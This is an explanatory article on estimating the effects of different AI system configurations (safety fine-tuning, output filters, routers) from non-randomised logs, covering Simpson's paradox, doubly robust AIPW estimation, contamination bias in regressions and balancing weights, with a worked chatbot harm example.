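# Comparing several AI configurations from non-randomised logs: doubly robust estimators, balancing weights and propensity models

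## What is being compared, and why do raw log averages mislead?

Developers of AI systems often run several versions, or configurations, of a system side by side. These may differ in the underlying model, the prompt that sets its behaviour, a filter on its output or how the developer trained it. A log records which configuration handled each request and how the response turned out, and developers would like to use it to learn which configuration works best or does least harm. This is a problem in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions, and it is hard when the developer didn't randomly assign requests to configurations. Most of the theory comes from statisticians, epidemiologists and economists, who have worked on the same problem for decades with patients in place of requests and treatments in place of configurations.

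Comparing configurations by their average logged outcomes can be badly wrong, and can even put them in reverse order. An invented example with round numbers shows why.

### Three configurations and one log

Suppose a provider runs a chatbot in three configurations. Configuration 0 has no added safeguard. Configuration 1 is the same model after safety fine-tuning, meaning extra training on examples of safe responses. Configuration 2 is the original model with an output filter, a second program that blocks responses it classes as harmful. The outcome is 1 if the response did harm and 0 if it didn't. We assume that outcomes are always logged correctly, which is a generous assumption.

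Of all requests, 80% are ordinary and 20% are sensitive. The provider is careful with sensitive requests, so it sends them to configurations 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. For ordinary requests, the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. Configuration 0 does harm on 1% of ordinary requests and 20% of sensitive ones, configuration 1 on 1% and 12%, and configuration 2 on 0.5% and 10%. So configuration 2, the output filter, has the lowest harm rate on both kinds of request, and configuration 0, which has no safeguard, is never better than either alternative.

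Per 100,000 requests, the log then looks like this:

| Configuration | Ordinary requests | Harmful | Sensitive requests | Harmful | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no added safeguard | 48,000 | 480 | 2,000 | 400 | 880 / 50,000 = 1.76% |
| 1, safety fine-tuning | 24,000 | 240 | 6,000 | 720 | 960 / 30,000 = 3.2% |
| 2, output filter | 8,000 | 40 | 12,000 | 1,200 | 1,240 / 20,000 = 6.2% |

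On the raw averages the unprotected model is the safest of the three and the filter more than triples the harm. Now compute what would happen if each configuration handled all the requests:

- Configuration 0: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.8%
- Configuration 1: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 12% = 3.2%
- Configuration 2: 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.4%

The raw averages reverse the correct order of the configurations. Both calculations use the same harm rates within each kind of request, and only the mix of requests differs. Sensitive requests make up 4% of what configuration 0 handled and 60% of what configuration 2 handled, so the filter's raw average mostly reflects how dangerous its requests were. Configuration 1's raw average is correct because it received 30% of each kind of request, which gave it the same 80/20 mix as the whole population.

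The deployed mix of configurations produces 3,080 harmful responses per 100,000 requests. A provider who trusted the raw averages would move all traffic to configuration 0, expecting that rate to fall to 1,760, but it would rise to 4,800.

Collecting more data doesn't correct this error. With 100,000 independent requests, a 95% confidence interval around configuration 0's raw average runs from about 1.64% to 1.88%, far below 4.8%. With ten million requests, the interval would be a tenth as wide but still centred on roughly the same wrong value.

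Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *Causal Probabilistic Programming via Magmadic Do-Notation* (2026) recounts a classic example, a 1986 observational study by Charig and colleagues in which open surgery looked slightly less successful than a form of closed surgery. Julious and Mullee identified the paradox in that study in 1994 and concluded that only randomised trials can demonstrate a treatment effect. The methods for non-randomised logs rest on a less strict view, that an observational comparison can be right if certain assumptions hold, but the analyst has to argue for those assumptions.

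Records of AI systems in real use show the same problem in a milder form. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7,156 pull requests (proposed code changes) that five coding agents made to GitHub projects, mostly in the first seven months of 2025. Project maintainers accepted 82.1% of documentation changes but 66.1% of new features, and the mix of tasks differed between agents. Bug fixes made up 41.6% of GitHub Copilot's pull requests, while new features made up 52.5% of Claude Code's. An agent's overall acceptance rate therefore depends partly on what people asked it to do. OpenAI Codex had a higher overall rate than Devin (77.9% against 61.6%), but Devin had the higher rate on test-writing tasks (64.7% against 59.6%).

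That is weak evidence for a reversal of the ranking. Only six of the study's 64 within-task comparisons stayed significant after a correction for multiple testing. These include Codex's lead over Devin on bug fixes (83.0% to 45.6%) but not Devin's lead on tests, so Codex still looks strong when the results are split by task. The period covered also affects the comparison. When Pinna and colleagues kept only the eleven weeks in which all five agents were active, Devin's acceptance rate rose to 68.0%, as expected given that it had been climbing. They make no causal claim because they did not control for users' expertise or the habits of particular projects.

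### What a log would have to contain

The correct calculation used every configuration's harm rate on each kind of request. We need some notation to explain when a developer can take those rates from a log.

The covariates $X$ are whatever the log records about a request or user before the system picks a configuration. In the example, $X$ is just "ordinary" or "sensitive". $A$ is the configuration that handled the request, and $Y$ is the logged outcome. The potential outcome $Y(a)$ is the result the request would have had under configuration $a$, whether or not $a$ handled it. With three configurations, every request has three potential outcomes, but the log contains only one. In *Causal LLM Routing*, Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025) contrast such logs with "full-feedback" datasets, which contain every model's result on every query. Full-feedback datasets are expensive to build and become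 outdated whenever a new model comes out.

We want to estimate each configuration's target mean, $\mu(a) = E[Y(a)]$, which is the average potential outcome of configuration $a$ over the same population of requests for every configuration. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) calls this the "marginal model value", meaning how well a model would do on average if the whole target population used it. The 4.8%, 3.2% and 2.4% above are target means.

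(Why not simply rerun the old requests through the other configurations? For a system that answers from stored inputs this is often feasible, and Jin and Syrgkanis build on it. But a rerun yields only the output the other configuration would have produced. How the user would have judged that output, or what they would have done with it, still has to come from somewhere.)

The propensity score $e_a(X) = P(A = a \mid X)$ is the probability that a request with covariates $X$ goes to configuration $a$. Each request has one score per configuration, and these scores sum to one. An ordinary request in the example has scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. *Propensity Score Weighting for Causal Inference with Multiple Treatments* (Li and Li, 2018) uses this definition for three or more groups, following the economist Guido Imbens (2000).

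Three assumptions connect the log to the target means.

Consistency means that the logged outcome is the potential outcome under the configuration used, $Y = Y(A)$. For recommender systems, *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) requires the result in a given context to depend only on the action the system took in that context. That is reasonable for a home page with a single recommendation slot, but doubtful for a feed with many slots or a social platform where users affect one another. Consistency fails for a chatbot when the filter blocks a response and the user rewords the question and sends it again, because the outcome of the second request then depends on the configuration that handled the first. It also fails when the label "configuration 2" covers two different versions of the filter.

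Unconfoundedness means that, among requests with the same logged covariates, assignment is unrelated to the potential outcomes. *Propensity Score Matching and Subclassification in Observational Studies with Multi-level Treatments* (2015) describes such assignment as "as good as random". Li and Li need only a weak form, which requires that, for each configuration $a$, whether a request went to $a$ is unrelated to $Y(a)$ given $X$. The running example satisfies this if the provider's system routes requests based only on their kind.

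Overlap means that every kind of request had some chance of going to every configuration, so $e_a(X) > 0$ throughout. In the example, the smallest propensity score is 10%.

With these in hand, the target mean follows in three steps:

$$E[Y(a)] = E\{E[Y(a) \mid X]\} = E\{E[Y(a) \mid A=a, X]\} = E\{E[Y \mid A=a, X]\}$$

The first equality is arithmetic, since an overall average is the weighted average of the group averages. The second uses unconfoundedness, which means that within a group of like requests, those that went to $a$ are representative of the rest. Overlap guarantees that each group has some requests that went to $a$. Consistency gives the last equality by replacing the potential outcome with the logged one, so the right-hand side contains nothing hypothetical. For configuration 0, the inner averages are 1% and 20%, and the outer average weights them 80 to 20, which gives 4.8%.

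The raw average, $E[Y \mid A=a]$, uses the same inner averages but weights them by the mix of requests that configuration $a$ received, which for configuration 0 is 96 to 4. Only the weights are wrong, so a correction must fix the weights, predict the missing outcomes, or do both, as doubly robust estimators do. A table of group averages is enough when there is one two-valued covariate, but real covariates include free text and months of account history, and no two requests match exactly.

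### How many decisions have this form?

*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) treats many development decisions as causal questions. A developer who changes the training data mixture, the prompt template, the retrieval system or the rule for routing queries to models wants to know how the change will affect later behaviour. That is a question about $Y(a)$, the outcome under configuration $a$, for some $a$ that the system did not always use. The developer usually tries to answer it with data from earlier versions of the system. If a router has been sending harder queries to a larger model, the larger model will look worse in the log than it is. The running example has the same structure, with harm in place of difficulty.

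Frauen and colleagues separate two easily confused questions: whether the data, under stated assumptions, determine the effect at all (identifiability), and how well the effect can be estimated from a finite sample (estimation). Their example is an AI judge that favours long responses, in a setting with no unbiased human labels. Scoring more examples with that judge gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity, and no estimator can correct the bias because the data don't contain the information needed to do so.

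Their paper is a position paper from KDD 2026, a data-mining conference, and reports no experiments. Its evidence on routing comes from Tsiourvas and colleagues, who trained routers on data with one observed outcome per query and tested them on two public benchmarks. They found that ignoring the bias from past routing made the learned router substantially worse. This is useful support, but it comes from benchmarks rather than production logs, and it concerns the related task of choosing a model for each query, not estimating each model's average over all queries.

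The framing seems hard to dispute, since the three-step derivation above is the same whether $A$ is a drug or a chatbot. Whether the assumptions hold for a given log is open to dispute, and Frauen and colleagues themselves list as an open question whether adjusting for the prompt and the logged context is enough.

### Who or what picks the configuration

How believable unconfoundedness is, and how much there is to estimate, depends on where the assignment came from.

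Logs are easiest to analyse when the system draws the configuration at random and records the probabilities it used, which can be as unequal as the operator likes. Douglas and colleagues study this case, in which the designer sets the probability of every action in every context. Unconfoundedness then holds by construction, because the designer knows everything that went into the draw. If the provider in the running example had logged its 60/30/10 and 10/30/60 splits, an analyst could weight each outcome by one over its recorded probability and would not need an assignment model (a fitted model of the propensity scores).

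*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public leaderboard where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, so the platform assigns a pair of models to each vote. The platform showed closely matched pairs more often because they were the hardest to separate, and its ranking weighted each vote by one over the probability of showing that pair. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) explains what happens without these weights. The usual ranking model gives each AI model a single score and predicts votes from the difference between two scores. If people's preferences don't fit one score per model, the fitted scores are a compromise among the pairs, and the pairs shown most often influence them most. Two platforms with identical users and models could then publish different rankings, even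 with unlimited votes, only because they sampled pairs differently.

Known probabilities do not guarantee a precise answer. In a simulation by Douglas and colleagues with 10,000 items to recommend, 1,000 observations under a well-aimed random rule gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 under a uniform one. Known probabilities can also be useless for comparing configurations if they are all one or zero. In September 2025 OpenAI announced, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, that a router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI (2025) confirmed the next month that such routing was in use. This is close to the running example, except that OpenAI's description mentions no random element. If a router sends every sensitive request to the same configuration,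 overlap fails, and the log contains no evidence of how the other configurations would have handled those requests.

Rollout rules based on customer tier or region are a second common way of assigning configurations, and they tend to have this defect. When OpenAI introduced age prediction (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026), it applied extra protections to accounts that a model judged likely to belong to someone under 18, and defaulted to the safer experience when in doubt. The change covered consumer plans and was due to reach the European Union some weeks later. Plan, region, date and predicted age therefore determined which configuration an account got. If the analyst includes all of them as covariates, there may be no comparable requests that got different configurations. Dropping region and comparing Europeans with everyone else restores overlap, but the analyst must then assume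 that region doesn't affect the potential outcomes once the other covariates are fixed. The analyst must also estimate the propensity scores given the remaining covariates, because nobody set them. A rollout that enrols a random 5% of each tier avoids these problems because its probabilities are known and lie strictly between zero and one.

Rules may also depend on more than the current request. OpenAI ran additional safety checks on some GPT-5.6 models. If an account had recently sent a high volume of cybersecurity or biology requests that OpenAI's systems flagged as risky, the checks could apply to everything the account sent, even a question about a recipe. An analyst with only the prompt text would see no reason for checking that question, so the covariates have to include the account's recent history.

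The third source is the users. Anthropic (2026) examined a week of Claude use in February 2026 and found that paying users chose Opus, then its most capable class of models, for 55% of computer and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. Opus's share of a task rose by 1.5 percentage points for every extra $10 in the hourly wage of people who do that work, and by 2.8 points among API customers. So a raw comparison of Opus with Anthropic's cheaper models would compare different mixes of tasks. It might also compare different people. In Jin and Syrgkanis's example, a reader who likes concise prose picks a model known for it and then rates its summaries more favourably.

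Nobody set the probabilities behind choices like these, so the analyst has to estimate them with an assignment model, for instance a regression that predicts the chosen configuration from the covariates. The model may be misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters gives the true probabilities. In the running example, a model that left out the kind of request would give every request the same propensity scores of 50%, 30% and 20%, the overall traffic shares. All requests sent to the same configuration would then get the same weight, so the weighted averages would equal the raw ones, 1.76%, 3.2% and 6.2%. A taste for concise prose is a worse problem if the log has no trace of it, because weighting by even the true probabilities given the logged covariates would leave the comparison biased.

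## How does the doubly robust estimator handle several configurations?

An analyst who distrusts the assignment model can instead predict the missing outcomes with an outcome model, which estimates the expected outcome under each configuration given the covariates. The result then depends just as heavily on the outcome model being correct. The doubly robust estimator uses both models and converges to the true value if either one is correct.

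Comparing $K$ configurations gives $K$ missing-data problems, and the analyst solves each with the same formula. A third configuration therefore adds one more problem of the same kind. To estimate the target mean of configuration 0, the analyst treats $Y(0)$ as known for the requests that configuration 0 handled and as missing for all the others. The analyst then does the same for configurations 1 and 2, always over the same full set of requests.

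The formula comes from work on missing data by Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao in 1994. Imbens extended the propensity score to several treatments in 2000. In *Efficient semiparametric estimation of multi-valued treatment effects under ignorability* (2010), Cattaneo derived the best precision that any well-behaved estimator of all the means can reach in large samples, and described two estimators that reach it.

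### From two one-model estimates to AIPW

The true expected outcome of configuration $a$ on requests with covariates $X$ is $m_a(X) = E[Y \mid A=a, X]$. A hat marks a fitted quantity, so $\hat m_a(X)$ is the outcome model's prediction and $\hat e_a(X)$ is the assignment model's propensity score.

The outcome model alone gives the estimate

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat m_a(X_i).$$

The analyst fits the model on the requests that configuration $a$ handled, predicts an outcome for every request in the log, and averages the predictions. For configuration 0 of the running example, a correct model predicts the true harm rates, 1% for ordinary requests and 20% for sensitive ones, which average 4.8% over all requests. But 96% of the requests configuration 0 handled were ordinary, so a model that is too simple will mostly fit those, and its predictions for sensitive requests may be far off.

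IPW (inverse probability weighting) uses only the assignment model:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1\{A_i=a\}\,Y_i}{\hat e_a(X_i)},$$

where $1\{A_i=a\}$ equals 1 if configuration $a$ handled request $i$ and 0 otherwise. Per 100,000 requests, configuration 0 did harm on 480 ordinary requests, each of which counts for $1/0.6$, and on 400 sensitive ones, each of which counts for 10. That makes 800 + 4,000 = 4,800, or 4.8% again.

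AIPW (augmented IPW) starts from the outcome model's prediction for every request and corrects it with the model's own errors, weighted by inverse probability:

$$\hat\mu(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat m_a(X_i) + \frac{1\{A_i=a\}\,\{Y_i-\hat m_a(X_i)\}}{\hat e_a(X_i)}\right].$$

The bracket is the request's score for configuration $a$. If another configuration handled the request, the score is just the prediction. Suppose configuration 0 handled a sensitive request and both models are right. If the response did harm, the score is $0.2 + 0.8/0.1 = 8.2$, and if it didn't, the score is $0.2 - 0.2/0.1 = -1.8$. Neither score is a valid probability, but one in five such responses does harm, so the scores average 0.2, which is the true probability of harm.

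Xu and Tan (2022), in *High-dimensional model-assisted inference for treatment effects with multi-valued treatments*, rearrange the same estimator as the IPW estimate minus a correction built from the outcome model. If the propensity scores are correct, this correction averages to zero whatever the outcome model predicts.

### Why one right model is enough

Treat the two fitted models as fixed functions and look at requests with the same covariates $X$. A share $e_a(X)$ of them went to configuration $a$, and their average error was $m_a(X)-\hat m_a(X)$. The average score is therefore

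$$\hat m_a(X) + \frac{e_a(X)}{\hat e_a(X)}\{m_a(X)-\hat m_a(X)\}.$$

By unconfoundedness, the average potential outcome of these requests is $m_a(X)$. Subtracting it and averaging over all requests leaves the bias:

$$\text{bias} = E\left[\left(\frac{e_a(X)}{\hat e_a(X)}-1\right)\{m_a(X)-\hat m_a(X)\}\right].$$

The first factor is zero everywhere if the assignment model is right, and the second is zero everywhere if the outcome model is right. Double robustness means only that one correct model is enough to remove the bias.

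For configuration 0, suppose the wrong assignment model again ignores the kind of request and gives every request a propensity score of 50%. Suppose also that the wrong outcome model predicts the raw average, 1.76% harm, for every request.

| Assignment model | Outcome model | Average prediction | Correction | AIPW estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (wrong) | Right | 4.80% | 0 | 4.80% |
| Right | Constant (wrong) | 1.76% | +3.04 points | 4.80% |
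| Constant (wrong) | Constant (wrong) | 1.76% | 0 | 1.76% |

In the second row, the correction is calculated from the constant model's errors. Per 100,000 requests, configuration 0 handled 48,000 ordinary ones, for which the model predicts 844.8 harmful responses and the actual number was 480. It also handled 2,000 sensitive ones, for which the model predicts 35.2 and the actual number was 400. The errors, actual minus predicted, are therefore −364.8 and +364.8. Dividing them by the correct probabilities gives −608 and +3,648, a net correction of 3,040 per 100,000. In the third row both errors get the same weight and cancel, so the estimate equals the misleading raw average.

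In practice both models will be somewhat wrong, but AIPW's bias is small when their errors are small, because it depends on the product of those errors. Suppose both models are right about ordinary requests. For sensitive ones, the assignment model gives configuration 0 a propensity score of 12% instead of 10%, and the outcome model predicts 18% harm instead of 20%. IPW would then underestimate the overall harm rate by 0.67 percentage points and the outcome model by 0.40, but AIPW would underestimate it by only 0.07.

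The product of the two models' errors can also make the estimate worse. If the assignment model estimated the 10% score as 2%, the outcome model's errors there would get five times their proper weight, and AIPW would come out 1.6 points too high, four times as far off as the outcome model alone. Xu and Tan cite Kang and Schafer's (2007) finding that AIPW can perform poorly even when the assignment model looks nearly correct. The doubly robust guarantee applies when one of the two models is right, and it doesn't make AIPW the most accurate choice when both are wrong.

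AIPW isn't the only estimator with this property. *Semi-parametric estimation of multi-valued treatment effects for the treated* (Zetterqvist and Waernbaum, 2020) studies another, for the effect on people who received a particular treatment. This estimator fits the outcome regression with weights from the assignment model, then averages the predictions. To estimate target means, it weights each request by $1/\hat e_a(X)$. If the regression is linear with an intercept, its weighted errors sum to zero. The AIPW correction is then zero, so the average prediction equals the AIPW estimate.

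### Fitting the two models

The usual assignment model for several configurations is multinomial logistic regression:

$$\hat e_a(X) = \frac{\exp\{\hat\gamma_a^{\top} f(X)\}}{\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\exp\{\hat\gamma_k^{\top} f(X)\}}.$$

Here $f(X)$ is a list of terms that the analyst builds from the covariates, such as prompt length, account age and their product. Each configuration has its own vector of coefficients $\hat\gamma_k$. The denominator makes the scores sum to one. The scores depend only on differences between the vectors, so the analyst sets one vector to zero and estimates the other $K-1$.

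Some analysts instead fit $K$ separate yes-or-no models, each predicting whether a request went to a particular configuration, often because their software offers nothing else. The resulting scores needn't sum to one. One defence is that the weights use only the score of the configuration that handled the request. *Estimation of Causal Effects with Multiple Treatments* (Lopez and Gutman, 2017) cites a comparison in which probabilities from a set of two-way models and from a joint model correlated at about 0.99.

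Poulos, Horvitz-Lennon and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted learning in observational studies with multi-valued treatments*, used simulations to test whether it matters if the propensity scores come from one joint model or a separate model for each treatment. A study of six antipsychotic drugs in nearly 39,000 adults motivated their work. They used targeted minimum loss-based estimation, a doubly robust method related to AIPW that adjusts the outcome model's predictions with the propensity scores before averaging them, and they fitted both the outcome and propensity models with an ensemble of machine-learning methods. The joint model improved coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, but didn't always reduce bias. They expect the choice to matter more for IPW, which has no outcome model to reduce the effect of bad weights. They also note that checking overlap requires every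 request's score for every configuration, so scores that don't sum to one complicate that check too.

Machine-learning methods reduce the risk that a model is too simple, but they can overfit, which can disable the correction in AIPW. If an outcome model is so flexible that it memorises the log, its error $Y-\hat m_a(X)$ is zero on every request that configuration $a$ handled. The correction is then also zero, and the estimate relies entirely on the outcome model, even if its predictions for the other requests are bad.

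Cross-fitting prevents this. The analyst splits the log into, say, five parts, fits both models on four of them, computes the scores on the fifth, and rotates until every request has a score from models that never used it. The estimate is the average of all the scores. (If one account sent many requests, they should all go into the same part, or the models will have seen near-copies of the requests they score.)

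Cross-fitting also simplifies the theory. The bias calculation above treated the fitted models as fixed functions, which isn't valid if they were fitted to the same requests used to compute the estimate. The proof in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for Average Treatment Effects from Multiple Datasets* (2024), which covers two arms, relies on the fitted outcome model behaving like a fixed function on the held-out part of the data. *Semiparametric Estimation on Multi-treatment Causal Effects via Cross-Fitting* (2022) extends the estimator to any number of treatments and uses cross-fitting to show that its errors are approximately normal in large samples, which justifies the usual confidence intervals.

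Sampling noise shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$. If each fitted model's error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, the product of the two errors shrinks faster than the noise, and the confidence interval doesn't need to account for it. With 10,000 requests, $n^{-1/4}$ is 10% and $n^{-1/2}$ is 1%. Cattaneo's theory sets the same $n^{-1/4}$ threshold for the fitted propensity scores. Flexible methods can meet this threshold when the true functions are smooth and there are few covariates, but it is much harder to be confident that they do when the covariates are as rich as those in real logs.

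### One covariance matrix for all the means

Every request has $K$ scores, one for each configuration. Subtracting a configuration's estimated mean from its score gives the request's value of the influence function, which measures how much the request raises or lowers that estimate. The covariance matrix of the $K$ scores across requests, divided by the number of requests $n$, is the estimated covariance matrix of the $K$ means.

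Cattaneo gives the matrix that this converges to when both models are right. Before the division by $n$, its entry for configurations $a$ and $b$ is

$$V_{ab} = E\left[1\{a=b\}\frac{\sigma_a^2(X)}{e_a(X)} + \{m_a(X)-\mu(a)\}\{m_b(X)-\mu(b)\}\right],$$

where $\sigma_a^2(X)$ is the variance of the outcome under configuration $a$ among requests with covariates $X$. This is also the efficiency bound, so no regular estimator has a smaller variance in large samples. Estimating the means one at a time and assembling the matrix afterwards loses nothing.

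For configuration 0 in the running example, the entry $V_{00}$ is the sum of three parts:

- noise on ordinary requests: $0.8 \times 0.0099/0.6 = 0.013$
- noise on sensitive requests: $0.2 \times 0.16/0.1 = 0.320$
- variation in harm rates between the two kinds: $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.19^2 = 0.006$

The total is 0.339. With 10,000 logged requests the standard error is $\sqrt{0.339/10{,}000}$, or 0.58 points, and the 95% interval is 4.8 ± 1.1 points. The same calculation gives 3.2 ± 0.6 for configuration 1 and 2.4 ± 0.5 for configuration 2.

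Configuration 0 handled half of all traffic but still has the widest interval. About 94% of the variance of its estimate comes from sensitive requests, and it handled only about 200 of them in the log of 10,000 requests.

The off-diagonal entries matter for comparisons because the variance of $\hat\mu(a)-\hat\mu(b)$ is $(V_{aa}+V_{bb}-2V_{ab})/n$. Configuration 0 does more harm than configuration 2 by 2.4 ± 1.2 points and more than configuration 1 by 1.6 ± 1.3. The gap between configurations 1 and 2 is 0.8 ± 0.8, so a log of this size is barely enough to distinguish the two safeguards. The covariances are tiny here because most of the variance is noise, and each configuration's noise comes from different requests. They would matter more for an outcome such as a quality score if request difficulty explained most of the variation under every configuration.

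All these intervals assume that both models are correct. If one is wrong, the estimate can still converge to the true value, but its interval may be misleading. The 95% coverage also applies to each mean or difference separately, not to all of them jointly.

Cattaneo's results show that IPW is generally less precise with the true assignment probabilities than with probabilities estimated from the log, so a provider that logged the true ones should not expect the best results from using them directly in IPW. In the example, IPW with the true probabilities gives 4.8 ± 1.3, while IPW with estimated probabilities matches AIPW's ± 1.1. Configuration 0 may by chance have received 9% or 11% of the sensitive requests in a given log instead of 10%, and the estimated probabilities adjust for that. AIPW makes this adjustment through its outcome model, so it can use the true probabilities without losing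 precision.

Cattaneo's own application shows other uses of the full matrix. Using records of births in Pennsylvania, he sorted mothers into six groups by how many cigarettes they smoked a day during pregnancy. Going from none to 1–5 cigarettes reduced average birth weight by 146 grams, and going on to 6–10 reduced it by another 71, while the later steps had small effects. The 75-gram difference between the first two reductions was statistically significant, and its standard error requires the covariances because the comparison involves three means. A joint test of 14 restrictions found no clear difference among the three heaviest-smoking groups in the means, quantiles or spread of birth weight ($p = 0.28$). Comparing all smokers with non-smokers could not have produced these results. *Estimation of multivalued treatment effects under conditional independence* describes a software command,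 poparms, that implements both of Cattaneo's estimators and produces the joint estimates.

### Separate two-way comparisons don't add up

With software for two treatments at hand, it is tempting to compare configurations 0 and 1 using only the requests that one of those two handled, then do the same for 1 and 2, and for 0 and 2. Lopez and Gutman found versions of this approach in economics, politics and public health. Their objection is that each comparison describes a different population. In the running example, an analyst who adjusts perfectly for the kind of request within each pair would get these harm rates:

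| Pair | Sensitive share of the pair's requests | Harm rates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 10% | 2.90% and 2.10% | 0.80 points |
| 1 and 2 | 36% | 4.96% and 3.92% | 1.04 points |
| 0 and 2 | 20% | 4.80% and 2.40% | 2.40 points |

Every line is correct for the requests it covers. But configuration 1 has a harm rate of 2.10% in one comparison and 4.96% in the next, and the first two differences add up to 1.84 points, not 2.40. Over the whole population the differences are 1.6, 0.8 and 2.4 points, so the first two do add up to the third. The filter still ranks best in this example because it is best on both kinds of request. If the better configuration depended on the kind of request, the three comparisons could form a circle, with 0 beating 1, 1 beating 2 and 2 beating 0.

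Matching has a similar problem. In one method that Lopez and Gutman review, the analyst pairs each member of the smallest group with a similar member of the second group and, separately, with a similar member of the third, and keeps the complete trios. They simulated this with groups of 400, 800 and 800 and two covariates. Among the matched units, the first group had medians of about 0.7 on both covariates. The second group matched it on the first covariate but had a median of 0.01 on the other, and the third group showed the reverse pattern, so the second and third groups remained quite unlike each other.

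AIPW avoids these problems because it averages every configuration's scores over all requests. A two-way analysis can also avoid them if its averages include the requests that went to the third configuration.

### One regression can mix up the effects

Another common shortcut is a single linear regression of the outcome on the covariates and an indicator for each configuration except one, the reference. Each indicator is 1 for requests that went to that configuration and 0 otherwise, and the analyst reads its coefficient as the configuration's effect relative to the reference. This is fairly safe with only two configurations, because if the covariate terms are flexible enough to capture the propensity score, the coefficient is a weighted average of the effects on different kinds of request, with no negative weights. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2024), in *Contamination Bias in Linear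 Regressions*, proved that this guarantee does not hold with three or more configurations.

In the running example, suppose the analyst regresses harm on indicators for configurations 1 and 2 and an indicator for sensitive requests. The true effect of safety fine-tuning is −1.6 points relative to configuration 0, but its coefficient is −0.43, even with unlimited data. The filter's true effect is −2.4, but its coefficient is −2.12. Confounding doesn't cause these errors, because the regression includes the only covariate that affects assignment.

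The trouble lies in how a regression separates the two indicators. To isolate configuration 1, it subtracts from that indicator the best straight-line prediction from the other variables. The true relationship isn't a straight line. If a request went to configuration 2, its chance of having gone to configuration 1 is zero whatever its kind. If it didn't, the chance is one third for an ordinary request and three quarters for a sensitive one. What remains after the subtraction is still related to configuration 2's indicator within each kind of request, so some of the filter's effect ends up in the coefficient for fine-tuning:

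$$\beta_1 = E[\lambda_{11}(X)\,\tau_1(X)] + E[\lambda_{12}(X)\,\tau_2(X)].$$

Here $\tau_a(X)=m_a(X)-m_0(X)$ is the effect of configuration $a$ on requests with covariates $X$. The weights $\lambda_{11}$ average one and $\lambda_{12}$ average zero. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues call the second term contamination bias.

In the example, $\lambda_{12}$ is 1/12 for ordinary requests and −1/3 for sensitive ones. The filter lowers harm by 0.5 points on ordinary requests and by 10 points on sensitive ones, so the contamination is +0.63 points. The first term is −1.07, since $\lambda_{11}$ underweights sensitive requests, and the sum is −0.43. The contamination would be zero if the filter had the same effect on every request, but that would be unusual for a safeguard.

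Contamination can also produce a nonzero estimate for a treatment that has no effect. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues imagine two schools that randomly assign pupils to normal classes, small classes or classes with a teaching aide, in proportions that differ between the schools. Small classes have no effect on anyone, and the aide raises scores by 1 in one school and has no effect in the other. The regression still estimates the effect of small classes as −0.47.

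Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues re-analysed six randomised trials and three observational studies of racial disparities to check for contamination. They found no evidence of it in the trials, where assignment probabilities varied little, but found statistically significant contamination in two of the three observational studies. A log in which assignment depends heavily on the request looks more like the observational studies.

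Their software reports the regression coefficient alongside the part due to the treatment's own effects. Its documentation, *Multiple Treatment Effects Regression*, includes an example on racial gaps in young children's test scores. For one group, contamination accounts for −0.04 of a coefficient of −0.24. The coefficient is still close to the unweighted average gap of −0.25 because the contamination happens to offset the regression's uneven weighting of different children. In the chatbot example, the two errors shift the coefficient in the same direction.

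One remedy is to let the covariates have different coefficients under each configuration. This is equivalent to fitting a separate outcome model for each configuration and averaging each model's predictions over all requests. In the running example it gives exactly −1.6 and −2.4. AIPW with separate outcome models does the same and adds the correction. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also consider regressions that use only the reference configuration and one other at a time. These remove the contamination and can be more precise when overlap is poor, but each regression weights the covariates differently, so the comparisons again cover different populations. Their third option uses the same weights for all configurations, which keeps the comparisons consistent but no longer estimates the average effect over all requests.

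## How do balancing weights differ from a propensity model?

AIPW needs a weight for every logged request. So far, those weights have come from fitting an assignment model and inverting its propensity scores. An analyst can also choose weights directly, without that model, so that each configuration's weighted requests resemble the whole log. Causal-inference researchers call these balancing weights, while survey statisticians, who have used one form called raking since 1940, call them calibration weights.

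*The Balancing Act in Causal Inference* (Ben-Michael, Feller and colleagues, 2021) explains that both methods aim to estimate the same inverse propensity weights, $1/e_a(X)$. When the requests that went to configuration $a$ are weighted this way in a large log, the average of any function of the covariates equals its plain average over all requests. No other weights based on the covariates do this for every function. An analyst can therefore estimate the weights either by modelling $e_a(X)$ and inverting it or by looking for weights that produce this balance.

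### The same answer by two routes

In the running example, configuration 0 handled 4,800 of the 8,000 ordinary requests and 200 of the 2,000 sensitive ones. A logistic regression with an indicator for sensitive requests returns these observed shares, 60% and 10%. Inverting them gives weights of 1.67 and 10, or 0.83 and 5 after rescaling to an average of one.

The balancing method calculates weights directly, without estimating probabilities. It gives all ordinary requests one weight and all sensitive requests another, so that the weights of the 5,000 requests sum to 5,000 and sensitive requests carry 20% of that total, their share of the whole log. The 200 sensitive requests must therefore carry 1,000, or 5 each, and the 4,800 ordinary ones must carry 4,000, or about 0.83 each.

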